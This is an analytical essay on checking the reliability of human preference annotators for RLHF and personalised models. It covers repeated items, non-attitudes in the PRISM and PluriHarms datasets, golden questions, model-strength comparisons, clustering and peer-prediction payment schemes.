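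*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) also links inconsistency to hard decisions. Participants decided which patient should receive the only available kidney, answering the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average. Changes were more common with harder decisions and slower responses. Careless clicking is usually fast, so slow, inconsistent answers suggest that people were trying to decide but found it difficult.

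If people waver this much, the repeated-item check needs far more duplicates than the earlier example suggested. If the ten people who compared chatbot replies considered every pair, their match rate of 68% implies that δ is about 0.64. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses 0.02 in its main calculations about pay and no value above 0.20 when it varies δ. With δ at 0.64, annotators with η of 0.95 and 0.8 would match on 67.1% and 64.4% of duplicates. A developer would need about 1,500 duplicates to distinguish them as well as 100 did in the earlier example. If the participants sometimes clicked without reading, δ is lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the match rate.

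Setting δ to 0.64 also lowers the threshold at which an expert who always picks the more popular reply is a better check than repeated questions. Careful annotators now need to pick that reply more than 68% of the time, instead of 95%. Repeats would still be the better check where tastes are evenly split, which is also where personalisation matters most.

### What repeats cost and why few datasets have them

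A developer who adds 100 duplicates to a weekly batch of 1,000 items pays for 10% more labels but saves the expert's time. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about how people want robots to behave, used a smaller check. Ten participants each judged 1,800 scenes, choosing one or more of five possible actions for each. The researchers repeated 20 scenes without marking them as repeats, which added about 1% to the work. They treated differences between participants as real preferences and judged reliability only by how many of a person's decisions stayed the same.

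Twenty repeats can be enough to identify an annotator who clicks at random, but they are too few to rank annotators who are fairly careful. In the example with δ = 0.1, the two annotators' match rates differ by less than 7 percentage points, and with 20 repeats each rate would have a standard error of 6 to 8 points.

*RobotEQ 3.0* also weighted each participant by their consistency when averaging results across people. Participants chose 2.24 actions per scene on average. Someone who picked actions at random at that rate would match about half of their own earlier decisions, and so get about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. Subtracting chance agreement first, as kappa does, would reduce that weight to about zero.

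A small check costs little, but few projects report one. The 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found came from an archive of more than 80,000, and over half of the 56 were about machine translation. Many papers in the archive had no use for the measure, but 56 is still very few. None of the 56 considered that an annotator's inconsistency might be informative as well as a quality problem.

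Developers of preference datasets have particular reasons to leave repeats out. When a project buys only one label per comparison, a second label from the same person looks like a wasted chance to cover a new pair. The check is also impossible with anonymous labels. A long interval makes it harder to get people to come back, and almost half of Abercrombie and colleagues' participants did not complete the study. Paid annotators will label a pair twice if asked, but chatbot users have little reason to. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls retesting the standard way to measure self-agreement and lists the time and money it requires as a drawback.

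Developers can't easily add repeated items to a finished dataset, because they would have to find the same annotators again, and the annotators' tastes may have changed. For datasets without repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues propose a diagnostic based on the distribution of answers.

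## Whether annotators have a stable preference to report

An annotator may answer the same question differently the second time because they were careless, because the choice was close, or because they had no preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that the third case may be common (*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, 2026, the final version of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). People who have no view still answer because the task requires it. Using more careful annotators would not solve this problem, and a personalised model could learn tastes that its user doesn't have.

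Ana, for example, knows that she likes brief replies. But suppose she also has to choose between "Hi there! How can I help?" and "Hello! What can I do for you?" She reads both, doesn't care, and picks the first. A week later, she picks the second. She was attentive both times, but neither label reflects a preference.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea comes from research on public opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy questions months apart, many people's answers on many issues were almost uncorrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

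The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever seems relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking already in their heads. This explains why people may choose option A over option B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. It also explains why "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different decisions about the same treatment.

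A constructed preference is a real judgement, but it depends on how the question was asked. Ben might choose a warm reply declining a wedding invitation if the prompt mentions his sister's feelings, and a blunt one if it says he is in a hurry. Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories and recommend handling each one differently.

| Category | Where the answer comes from | Typical sign | Recommended response |
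|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | The answer changes when the same item returns | Drop the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot | The answer changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or reads the criterion differently | Illogical scores, or groups that answer the same item differently | Fix the question or screen annotators |
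| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may not be firm yet | The answer holds over time and across wordings, and fits the person's behaviour | Train on the label |

### Different readings of "helpful"

Suppose annotators are asked to pick the more helpful reply. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third looks for steps to act on. They may interpret the word differently even if they agree on what makes a good reply.

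If an annotator applies the same reading every time, their answers will stay the same when the developer repeats an item, swaps the order of the replies or rewords the prompt. These checks only compare a person's answers with each other, so they can't reveal a reading that never changes, just as asking people their height twice can't reveal that they always add three centimetres.

Ghafouri and colleagues say that when annotators disagree because they read a question differently, the developer should fix the question rather than personalise the model. They suggest finding such cases through interviews and differential item functioning, a statistical method that looks for items that work differently for different groups. A comparison of groups can't show how one user reads "helpful", so a developer personalising a model would have to ask that user or avoid the word. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*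 avoided it by asking participants which answer they would prefer to receive.

For personalisation, the line between a reading and a taste is also less sharp than the four categories imply. If Ben reads "helpful" as "informative" because he wants information from a chatbot, his reading is part of his taste. His label misrepresents that taste only if he sets it aside and applies what he thinks the company means.

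### The PRISM and PluriHarms datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets in which the same person had scored several similar items.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each later message. The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good. They acknowledge that a slider makes each person's scores noisier than a simple choice would.

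*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studies harm ratings of prompts instead of replies. A hundred people in the United States scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers excluded another eight people who failed an attention check. They had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, ranging from innocent to clearly harmful, and then selected mostly borderline ones.

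### What Ghafouri and colleagues found

The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By that rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, reply and model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into their four categories.

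| What the prompt was | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting, thanks or similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A factual question | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A matter of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| A moral or political matter | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A request for a piece of work, such as a story | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
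| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

One example of a constructed preference involves a non-committal reply to the question of whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. An annotator who rated the reply twice gave it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. In an example of a measurement artifact, an annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question.

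The paired ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three of these pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings on them were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be worse than the other, and 7.9% of the paired ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points.

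### Similar prompts can deserve different scores

The headline percentages include many differences unrelated to unstable preferences. In PRISM, annotators scored replies, but the researchers matched pairs by prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator may have liked one reply more than the other.

The paper reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, and concludes that inconsistency is routine for the typical annotator. The 56.4% figure can't describe the 683 pairs, because an earlier draft reported that only 27% of annotators had even one inconsistent pair, which would make the median 0%. It appears to come from a much larger pool in the paper's appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent.

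The size of the pool suggests that it probably consists mostly of pairs in which one person scored two models' replies to the same prompt. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), PRISM participants scored 29,347 opening replies in 7,978 conversations, or nearly four per conversation, which makes roughly 40,000 such pairs. A search for similar prompts would pick up all of them. Large gaps are normal in these pairs. According to calculations in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), PRISM participants gave an average of 81.7 to the replies they chose and 54.1 to the rest. A 15-point gap between two different replies is a preference, which is what PRISM set out to record, so the 56.4% is very weak evidence of instability.

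The 35.7% for PluriHarms also includes sensible answers. In the four pairs where one prompt was worse, the researchers counted annotators as inconsistent if they scored the worse prompt at least 15 points higher. When the researchers later analysed the same ratings by direction, they classified such answers as consistent. The appendix's counts imply that about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs (44%) involved such answers.

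The three equivalent pairs are better evidence, although a single researcher decided that they were equivalent. The two reactor prompts had average scores of 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group found the first more harmful. They may have been swayed by its wording or noticed a real difference. The averages for a pair about finding weaknesses in software were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of annotators scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Since the group saw no overall difference, this looks more like individual instability. Only 5% of annotators gave scores that far apart on the third pair, two innocuous questions about executives' education.

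### What the 44 identical items can show

Using identical items avoids the problem of comparing different things, but the researchers selected these items because their scores differed, so they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all PRISM scores or even of all scores for greetings. The cases also overlap, since the greeting with three scores yields three pairs.

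The researchers used their judgement to assign the categories, based partly on the type of content. They reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so an unstable score for one had to be a non-attitude. They then cite the link between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but that link follows largely from how they sorted the cases. The table shows which content received unstable scores, but it can't show what the annotators were thinking.

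The scores may not all have come from different occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model, and these could be identical. Some of the 44 prompts are remarks that few people would type twice, such as "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled." In those cases, the annotator probably saw two identical replies side by side and had to score both before choosing one. The annotator may have moved one slider further than the other just to make that choice, which wouldn't show that a preference had changed over time.

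Carelessness could also explain many of the cases. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and that they vary with content and wording. The first point is weak, because PluriHarms had only three checks, and someone who ignored one item in five would still pass all three more than half the time. The second point doesn't rule out carelessness either, because people may well skim a greeting and read a political answer closely.

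### Consistent annotators or strict ones?

For datasets without repeated items, the diagnostic is the inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues group the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they calculate the variance of the annotator's scores within the theme and divide it by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything that annotator scored. A ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much within the theme as they do in general, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators' average ratios were below 1.

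Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts within a theme were, so the ratio reflects both how unstable an annotator's judgments are and how carefully the annotator distinguishes between prompts. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between a mild question about privacy and a dangerous one will have widely spread scores, while one who gives every privacy prompt the same score will look very consistent.

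This affects the paper's claim that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65. Strictness alone might produce this link, though not for someone who scores everything between 80 and 100, because the low variance would appear in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancel out. But suppose two annotators give every prompt either 0 or 100 and never change their minds. The strict one gives 100 to 90% of the prompts in a particularly harmful theme and to 80% of all prompts. The lenient one gives 100 to 50% of the prompts in that theme and to 40% of all prompts.

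- Strict annotator: (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.56
- Lenient annotator: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 1.04

Both annotators are perfectly stable, but the ratio makes the strict one look far more stable. The effect can reverse in a mild theme, so the overall result depends on which themes are most common in the data.

The same problem affects the finding that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering removed the half of annotators with the higher ratios, who were also more lenient, so verdicts could change just because the remaining annotators were stricter. A developer who filtered this way would be selecting for a point of view, much as an agreement test does. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the appendix's simulations of five-annotator panels, the verdict flipped for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came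 from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 18.7% of prompts, so the published figure may combine both simulations.

### Wavering as a weak preference

People may still have preferences even if their answers really are unstable. Economists often describe choices with random-utility models, in which the value of each option to a person is the sum of a stable part and a random part that varies between occasions. The Bradley-Terry formula can be read as one of these models. Someone who chooses the brief reply 70% of the time has a weak preference for it, and the percentage measures the strength of that preference.

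If a person chooses one reply with probability p each time, two answers will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports repeat rates of 58.6% for slight preferences and 73.9% for strong ones. If p was the same for every pair in each group, these rates correspond to choosing the favoured reply about 71% and 85% of the time, or to Bradley-Terry score differences of about 0.9 and 1.7. These rough estimates follow the pattern a random-utility model predicts.

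Ghafouri and colleagues accept that more flexible noise models exist, such as ones with a separate noise level for each annotator. They answer that the four categories need different remedies, and that one measure of noise can't tell the categories apart. They also argue that the noise isn't symmetric, because inconsistent annotators are more lenient. The second argument relies on the inconsistency ratio, so it isn't very persuasive.

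The first argument works well for constructed preferences. If Ben prefers the warm reply under one wording and the blunt reply under another, averaging his answers suggests that he barely cares, even though he has a clear preference each time. The argument is weaker for non-attitudes. A random-utility model would correctly give Ana's two greetings equal scores, since she likes them equally, but it would need several answers to do so.

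A developer could test which account fits by showing the same person two wordings of a question on different days. The person should lean the same way under both wordings if the preference is merely weak, but the lean should shift if the person constructs the preference from the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend preparing second wordings for 10–15% of items. In the cheaper version of their design, each annotator sees only one wording, which is enough to find badly worded items. For personalisation, each person needs to see both, because otherwise a difference in answers between wordings could be due to differences between people.

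### What this means for one person's model

Good evidence suggests that individuals' scores are partly stable. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 100 of a person's harm ratings and had it predict that person's other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. If everyone's scores were non-attitudes, a person's own ratings would have been no more useful than the group's. Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict each person generally is, so the result doesn't prove that people have settled views on each kind of harm.

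The evidence on chatbot replies is less encouraging. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the PRISM scores to train one model on all participants' pooled preferences and another that also learned a representation of each user. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to both models without knowing which was which. They preferred both to an ordinary model, but the individual version was only marginally better than the pooled one. Unstable preferences would help explain this small difference. But the PRISM participants had given only about 49 scores each on average, and their tastes may have been similar to begin with or have changed since the original study.

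Personalisation also makes it more important to know which of a person's labels express a preference. A model trained on a few dozen of Ana's labels could learn that she prefers one greeting when she actually wavered between them. Discarding all her labels for that reason would be just as bad, since it would lose her firm preference for brevity.

Reliability may therefore depend more on the topic than on the person. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio in PluriHarms, differences between themes explained over four times as much variance as differences between annotators, and traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of it. The ratio's flaws make this result only suggestive. Still, a developer could check each user's consistency separately for length, tone and other qualities, and personalise only those on which the user has a stable preference.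 For the rest, the model could use the shared score.

The easiest improvement is to let annotators say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option and advise developers not to penalise annotators for using it. Ana could then mark the greetings "unsure", and the developer would learn that she has no preference without asking her twice.

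## Checks that use known answers or other people's labels

Repeated items show whether annotators answer consistently, but someone who always picks the longer reply without reading will pass that test. To catch that person, a developer needs an outside standard that doesn't count Ben's preference for detail as a mistake. Questions that Ana and Ben would answer the same way are one possible source.

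### Golden questions

A golden question is an item with a known answer that the developer mixes in with the real items, as Scale AI did with its benchmark items in 2019. For the wine-stain question, one reply could explain how to treat the stain and the other how to remove candle wax. Ana and Ben would both choose the first, and Cal would choose it half the time.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two criteria for a good golden question. Its answer should be nearly certain, because a careful annotator and a random one look alike on a question that splits people evenly. It should also have the same format as the real items, or annotators could spot it and try hard only on the golden questions. The researchers recommend using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators could game a check that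 uses very few.

In the formula for expert audits, this means choosing items on which c, the overlap between the annotator's taste and the expert's, is close to 1. The share of correct answers is then about (1 + η)/2, so an annotator who gets 90% right considers about 80% of items. By the comparison in *How Humans Help LLMs*, golden questions with c = 0.9 would need about a sixth as many items as repeated questions, if people change their answers as often as the ten participants who judged chatbot replies again after three days.

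Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find suitable pairs in a large dataset. The model predicts the probability p that people prefer one reply, and they define certainty as 2 × |p − ½|. If the model's scores for the two replies differ by 1, p is 73% and the certainty is 0.46. If they differ by 5, p is 99.3% and the certainty is 0.99. The developer uses the pairs with the highest certainty as golden questions. On most of the six preference datasets Liu and colleagues tested, the model's predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time. However, some of those recorded choices were not human preferences. GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind one dataset, and for another the researchers counted the safe reply as the preferred one.

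A developer can also pay a bonus to annotators who do well on the golden questions, but annotators will adjust to the test. If there are 100 golden questions, a careful person is almost sure to pass, and so can relax until their work is only just good enough. The developer then has to set the pass mark close to the standard they want, and some people who meet that standard will miss the bonus by bad luck. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of missing it this way shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the chance by a factor of about 2.4. In an ordinary statistical test, where nobody reacts to the pass mark, the chance would fall exponentially.

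They tested their questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person saw nine pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF and chose the safer reply in each. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions were ordinary-looking pairs on which a reward model's confidence was above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which reply to select, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows how well people did on the other seven pairs.

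| Type of golden question | People with both golden questions right | People with at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

As the researchers predicted, the ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones better, but the evidence for this is weak. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, less than a third of one answer per person. Even if half of each group had failed, that difference would have a standard error of about 5 points.

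A larger gap also doesn't necessarily make a question a better test of attention. Someone with an unusual idea of safety could read every word and still fail an ordinary-looking golden question and several other items. One golden pair consisted of two replies to a request for an efficient way to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. One reply suggested licensed contractors, and the other said there was no efficient and legal way. The second is probably safer, but a careful reader might hesitate despite the reward model's near-certainty.

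### What a certain answer leaves out

In that experiment, the researchers told people to choose the safer reply and selected pairs with a fairly clear answer, so differences in taste had little effect. Golden questions generally have this limit. Ana and Ben both pass a good one because it concerns nothing they disagree about, so passing is weak evidence about the labels a personalised model most needs, the ones where their tastes differ. Ben might get a perfect golden score by rejecting every irrelevant reply, but choose brief replies elsewhere because he thinks the company wants them. The model would then learn a taste he doesn't have.

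Obvious questions also take less work. An annotator can reject advice about candle wax at a glance, but has to read both replies to choose between two good ones about wine. An annotator who skims will therefore look more attentive on golden questions than on close pairs, and the formula can't represent this difference because it uses a single η for all items.

Choosing golden questions with a reward model can make the check depend on taste again. The model is trained on many people's pooled labels, so it also assigns high certainty to pairs that differ only in a quality most people like. If 95% of annotators prefer the detailed reply in a pair, a well-fitted model gives that reply a probability of 95%, which is a certainty of 0.9. If four of the 20 golden questions are such pairs, Ana, who always prefers the brief reply, gets only 16 right. Her 80% accuracy implies an η of 0.6, the same as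 for someone who guesses on 40% of items.

A very high threshold such as 99.99% would exclude these pairs if the model's probabilities were accurate. But the test on six datasets can't confirm their accuracy, because a sizeable minority could have chosen the other reply even with a match rate just above 90%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the model's candidates. For a personalised model, those experts should include people with different tastes, and the wrong reply in each question should have a fault that people would reject whatever their taste, such as answering something the user didn't ask. It also helps if the correct reply is the longer one only half the time, so that someone who always picks the longer reply without reading scores about 50%.

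### Replies from a stronger and a weaker model

Golden questions work for paid annotators, who label whatever the developer sends them. Chatbot users ask their own questions. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, but OpenAI can't slip in a prompt that the user didn't write. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li propose a check for this situation. One of the two replies comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. A user who reads both should choose the stronger model's reply more often than not, while a user who clicks at random will choose it half the time:

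P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the share of comparisons in which the stronger model's reply would win if everyone paid attention. If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 80% of the time, and a user with η = 0.5 picks it 65% of the time. This is the audit formula with the stronger model in place of the expert, so a user's choices alone can't separate μ from η.

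For most of their analysis, Cai and Li get round this by assuming that μ is known and is the same for every user. They suggest that engineers or language experts could measure it by labelling a few tens of comparisons. An algorithm then estimates how attentive the users are:

1. Start with a guess about the mix of users, for example that 30% are casual with η = 0.3 and 70% are attentive with η = 0.9.
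2. For each user, count how often they picked the stronger model, and use the count to work out how likely they are to be casual or attentive.
3. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the share of casual users and the two values of η.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle, then rank the users and drop the labels of the least attentive.

The estimate uses only the counts, not the text of the questions and replies. With enough users and enough labels from each, the estimated mix is close to the true one. Estimates for a single user are much less precise. With 50 comparisons and μ = 0.8, a half-attentive user's η estimated from the count alone has a standard error of about 0.22.

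Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with up to 50 labels each. A simulated user chose the reply that a reward model scored higher when attentive, and chose at random otherwise. They dropped the fifth of users who seemed least attentive and trained a language model on the remaining labels. They then counted how often the trained model's replies scored higher than those of the same model before training. Across eight combinations of model, dataset and user mix, filtering raised this win rate by 1 to 8 percentage points. The benefit depended on how different the two models that wrote the replies for labeling were.

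| Models that wrote the replies | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered by estimated η | Win rate, filtered by true η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

These results are good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. But the researchers gave every attentive simulated user the same preferences, those of the reward model they also used to judge the results. They therefore did not test the algorithm on attentive users with different preferences.

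### An attentive user who likes the weaker model's style

Suppose the developer measures μ as 0.7, and the weaker model writes shorter replies. Ana reads every pair. Sometimes the stronger model's reply is so much better that she picks it despite its length, but she picks each model half the time. Putting her 50% into the formula gives η = (0.5 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = 0, the same score Cal gets for clicking at random.

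| User | Own μ | True η | Picks the stronger model | Estimated η if μ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, average taste | 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| Cal, who clicks at random | any | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Ana, who likes the weaker model's brevity | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Reads everything, strongly prefers the weaker model's style | 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 0 |
| Reads half, strongly prefers the stronger model's style | 0.9 | 0.5 | 70% | 1 |

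For the user who picks the stronger model only 30% of the time, the formula gives η = −1. Attentiveness can't be negative, so the closest allowed value is 0. But a random clicker would pick the weaker model in at least 35 of 50 comparisons only about once in 300 tries, so this count is strong evidence that the user was paying attention. The user who reads only half the pairs gets a perfect score because, in the pairs they do read, they prefer the stronger model often enough to offset their guesses on the rest. A developer who filtered by these estimates would keep that user's labels and delete Ana's.

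The engineers' own taste also affects their measurement of μ. If they like detail more than most users do, they will set μ too high, and everyone else will look less attentive than they are. With 50 labelled comparisons, a μ of 0.74 also has a standard error of about 0.06 from chance alone.

The danger is smaller when one model is much worse than the other. Few people would prefer Qwen 0.5B for its style if its answers were often wrong, so almost everyone's own μ would be close to 1. But a model learns little about taste from such pairs, and Cai and Li cite research showing that training suffers when the losing replies are too weak. A developer could occasionally use lopsided pairs to check attention, as with golden questions, and learn each user's taste from pairs whose replies are similar in quality.

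Cai and Li accept that μ may vary and suggest ways to allow for it. One is to give each group of users its own μ. They simulated 5,000 users in two groups, with a μ of 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other, and the algorithm roughly recovered the mix of attentiveness, but it was given each user's group as an input. Their example of real groups is PhD students in mathematics, chemistry and biology, who ask about different subjects. Ana and Ben may both ask about laundry, so sorting by subject would put them in the same group.

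Another suggestion is to estimate each user's μ by having a reward model score the replies that user saw. This accounts for some people asking questions on which the two models are closer in quality. It doesn't help Ana, because a shared reward model would also score the replies she saw by the pooled taste. To judge her fairly, the developer would need to know which other users share her taste.

### Agreement among people with similar taste

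If the developer knows who likes brief replies, Ana's agreement rate with those people becomes useful again. Within such a group, c is close to 1, so low agreement is a sign of carelessness.

A developer needs several labels from each annotator to place them in the right group. In the earlier example, only the 40 pairs out of 100 that depended on length help with this. Suppose an annotator picks the reply their group likes on 80% of such pairs. (The 68% repeat rate for chatbot replies implies the same figure if each choice varies independently.) A developer who puts the annotator in whichever group they side with more often will be wrong about 6% of the time after five such pairs and 0.4% of the time after 15. Getting 15 such pairs takes about 38 labels.

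That is a manageable number, but it holds only if the developer already knows what the two groups like and the groups differ on many pairs. If they differ on only one pair in 20, getting the same 15 useful pairs requires 300 labels.

Usually the developer has to discover the groups too. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this by training one reward model for each cluster of annotators and assigning each annotator to the cluster whose model best predicts their labels. People in a cluster need not have labelled the same items, because a reward model can score any pair, so the approach could in principle suit chatbot users who all ask different questions. If there are too few clusters, each reward model averages over people who want different things, but if there are too many, each has too few labels to learn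 from. Park and colleagues tested the method with two clusters and five annotators, each of whom had made 5,373 comparisons. Ordinary users give far fewer labels; participants in PRISM, for example, gave about 49 scores each.

Every annotator, including Cal, is placed in the cluster that best fits their labels, and chance can make that fit look better than it is. If Cal labels 20 pairs and there are ten clusters with unrelated tastes, a typical cluster will match about ten of Cal's labels, but the best-fitting one will match about 13 by chance. A developer who measured Cal's agreement with that cluster on the same 20 pairs would get about 67% instead of 50%. The developer can avoid this by using some of a person's labels to choose the cluster and the rest to check agreement.

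Even then, high agreement within a cluster doesn't prove careful reading, since people who pick the longer reply without reading either one will be placed in Ben's cluster and agree with it.

### Paying people by how their answers relate to others'

Economists and computer scientists have worked on the similar problem of how to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. One approach, peer prediction, pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

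*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) credits peer prediction to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser and describes its main weakness. An annotator whose peers are honest does best by answering honestly, but the whole group may earn more by agreeing to answer dishonestly. The simplest version pays two annotators whenever they choose the same reply, so both can earn the maximum by always choosing the first one.

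Dasgupta and Ghosh solved this for questions with two options by adding a penalty, and Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues built on their method in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. Ana earns one point if she and a peer choose the same reply to a pair they both labelled. She loses one point if the position of the reply she chose on a second pair (first or second) matches the position of the reply the peer chose on a third. The developer shuffles the order of the replies, so honest choices on different pairs match half the time. In the table, Eve is another careful annotator who likes brief replies.

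| What the two annotators do | Match on the shared pair | Match on different pairs | Ana's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Eve both choose honestly | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Ana chooses honestly, Cal clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ana and Eve both always click the first reply | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ana and Ben choose honestly, 40% of pairs depend on length | 60% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Ana and Ben choose honestly, all pairs depend on length | 0% | 50% | −0.5 |

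Annotators who click without looking earn nothing on average, whether they click at random or always choose the same option. But honest annotators with different tastes earn little from each other, and can even lose points. Suppose seven of ten careful annotators, including Ana, like brief replies, the other three, including Ben, like detail, and the choice depends on length in 40% of pairs. If peers are drawn at random, Ana expects 0.37 points per shared pair and Ben expects 0.19. Ben would more than double his expected payment, to 0.41, by pretending to like brief replies.

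*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020; first version 2017) adapts the payments to annotators who differ. The method clusters annotators by their answers and estimates, for each pair of clusters, which combinations of answers occur more often than chance. Those combinations earn points on a shared pair of outputs and incur penalties on unrelated pairs. If Ana and Ben always disagree on shared pairs, the rule pays them for disagreeing. Their answers also differ on half of the unrelated pairs, so each expects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, as much as Ana earns with Eve.

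Grouping annotators into clusters also reduces the amount of data needed. A thousand annotators form 499,500 pairs, but four clusters have only ten relationships to estimate, counting each cluster's relationship with itself. On eight real datasets of crowd workers' labels, Agarwal and colleagues found that a fairly small number of clusters gave accurate enough results.

They prove that annotators, even if they coordinate in advance, can earn at most slightly more than they would by answering honestly. The margin depends on the errors in clustering and estimation. The proof assumes that annotators know nothing about an item except their own answer to it. This is doubtful for preference labels, because Ben can see which reply is shorter and guess what most people will choose. When 40% of pairs depend on length, Ana and Ben still agree more often than they would by chance, so the adapted rule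 pays them for agreeing, and Ben still gains by copying the majority. If all ten annotators always picked the longer reply, each would expect to earn 0.5 points, more than any of them earns by answering honestly.

Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. Many peer prediction methods require everyone to start with the same expectations about the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differing expectations. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) note that the usual guarantee is only that honesty gives the highest average score, which is enough if people value each extra point equally. They don't when a bonus depends on reaching a threshold, as in the golden-question experiment. Zhang,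 Pennock and Xu's method, for questions with two options, keeps honesty the best choice under a much wider range of rewards. Neither change would stop Ben from guessing what the majority likes.

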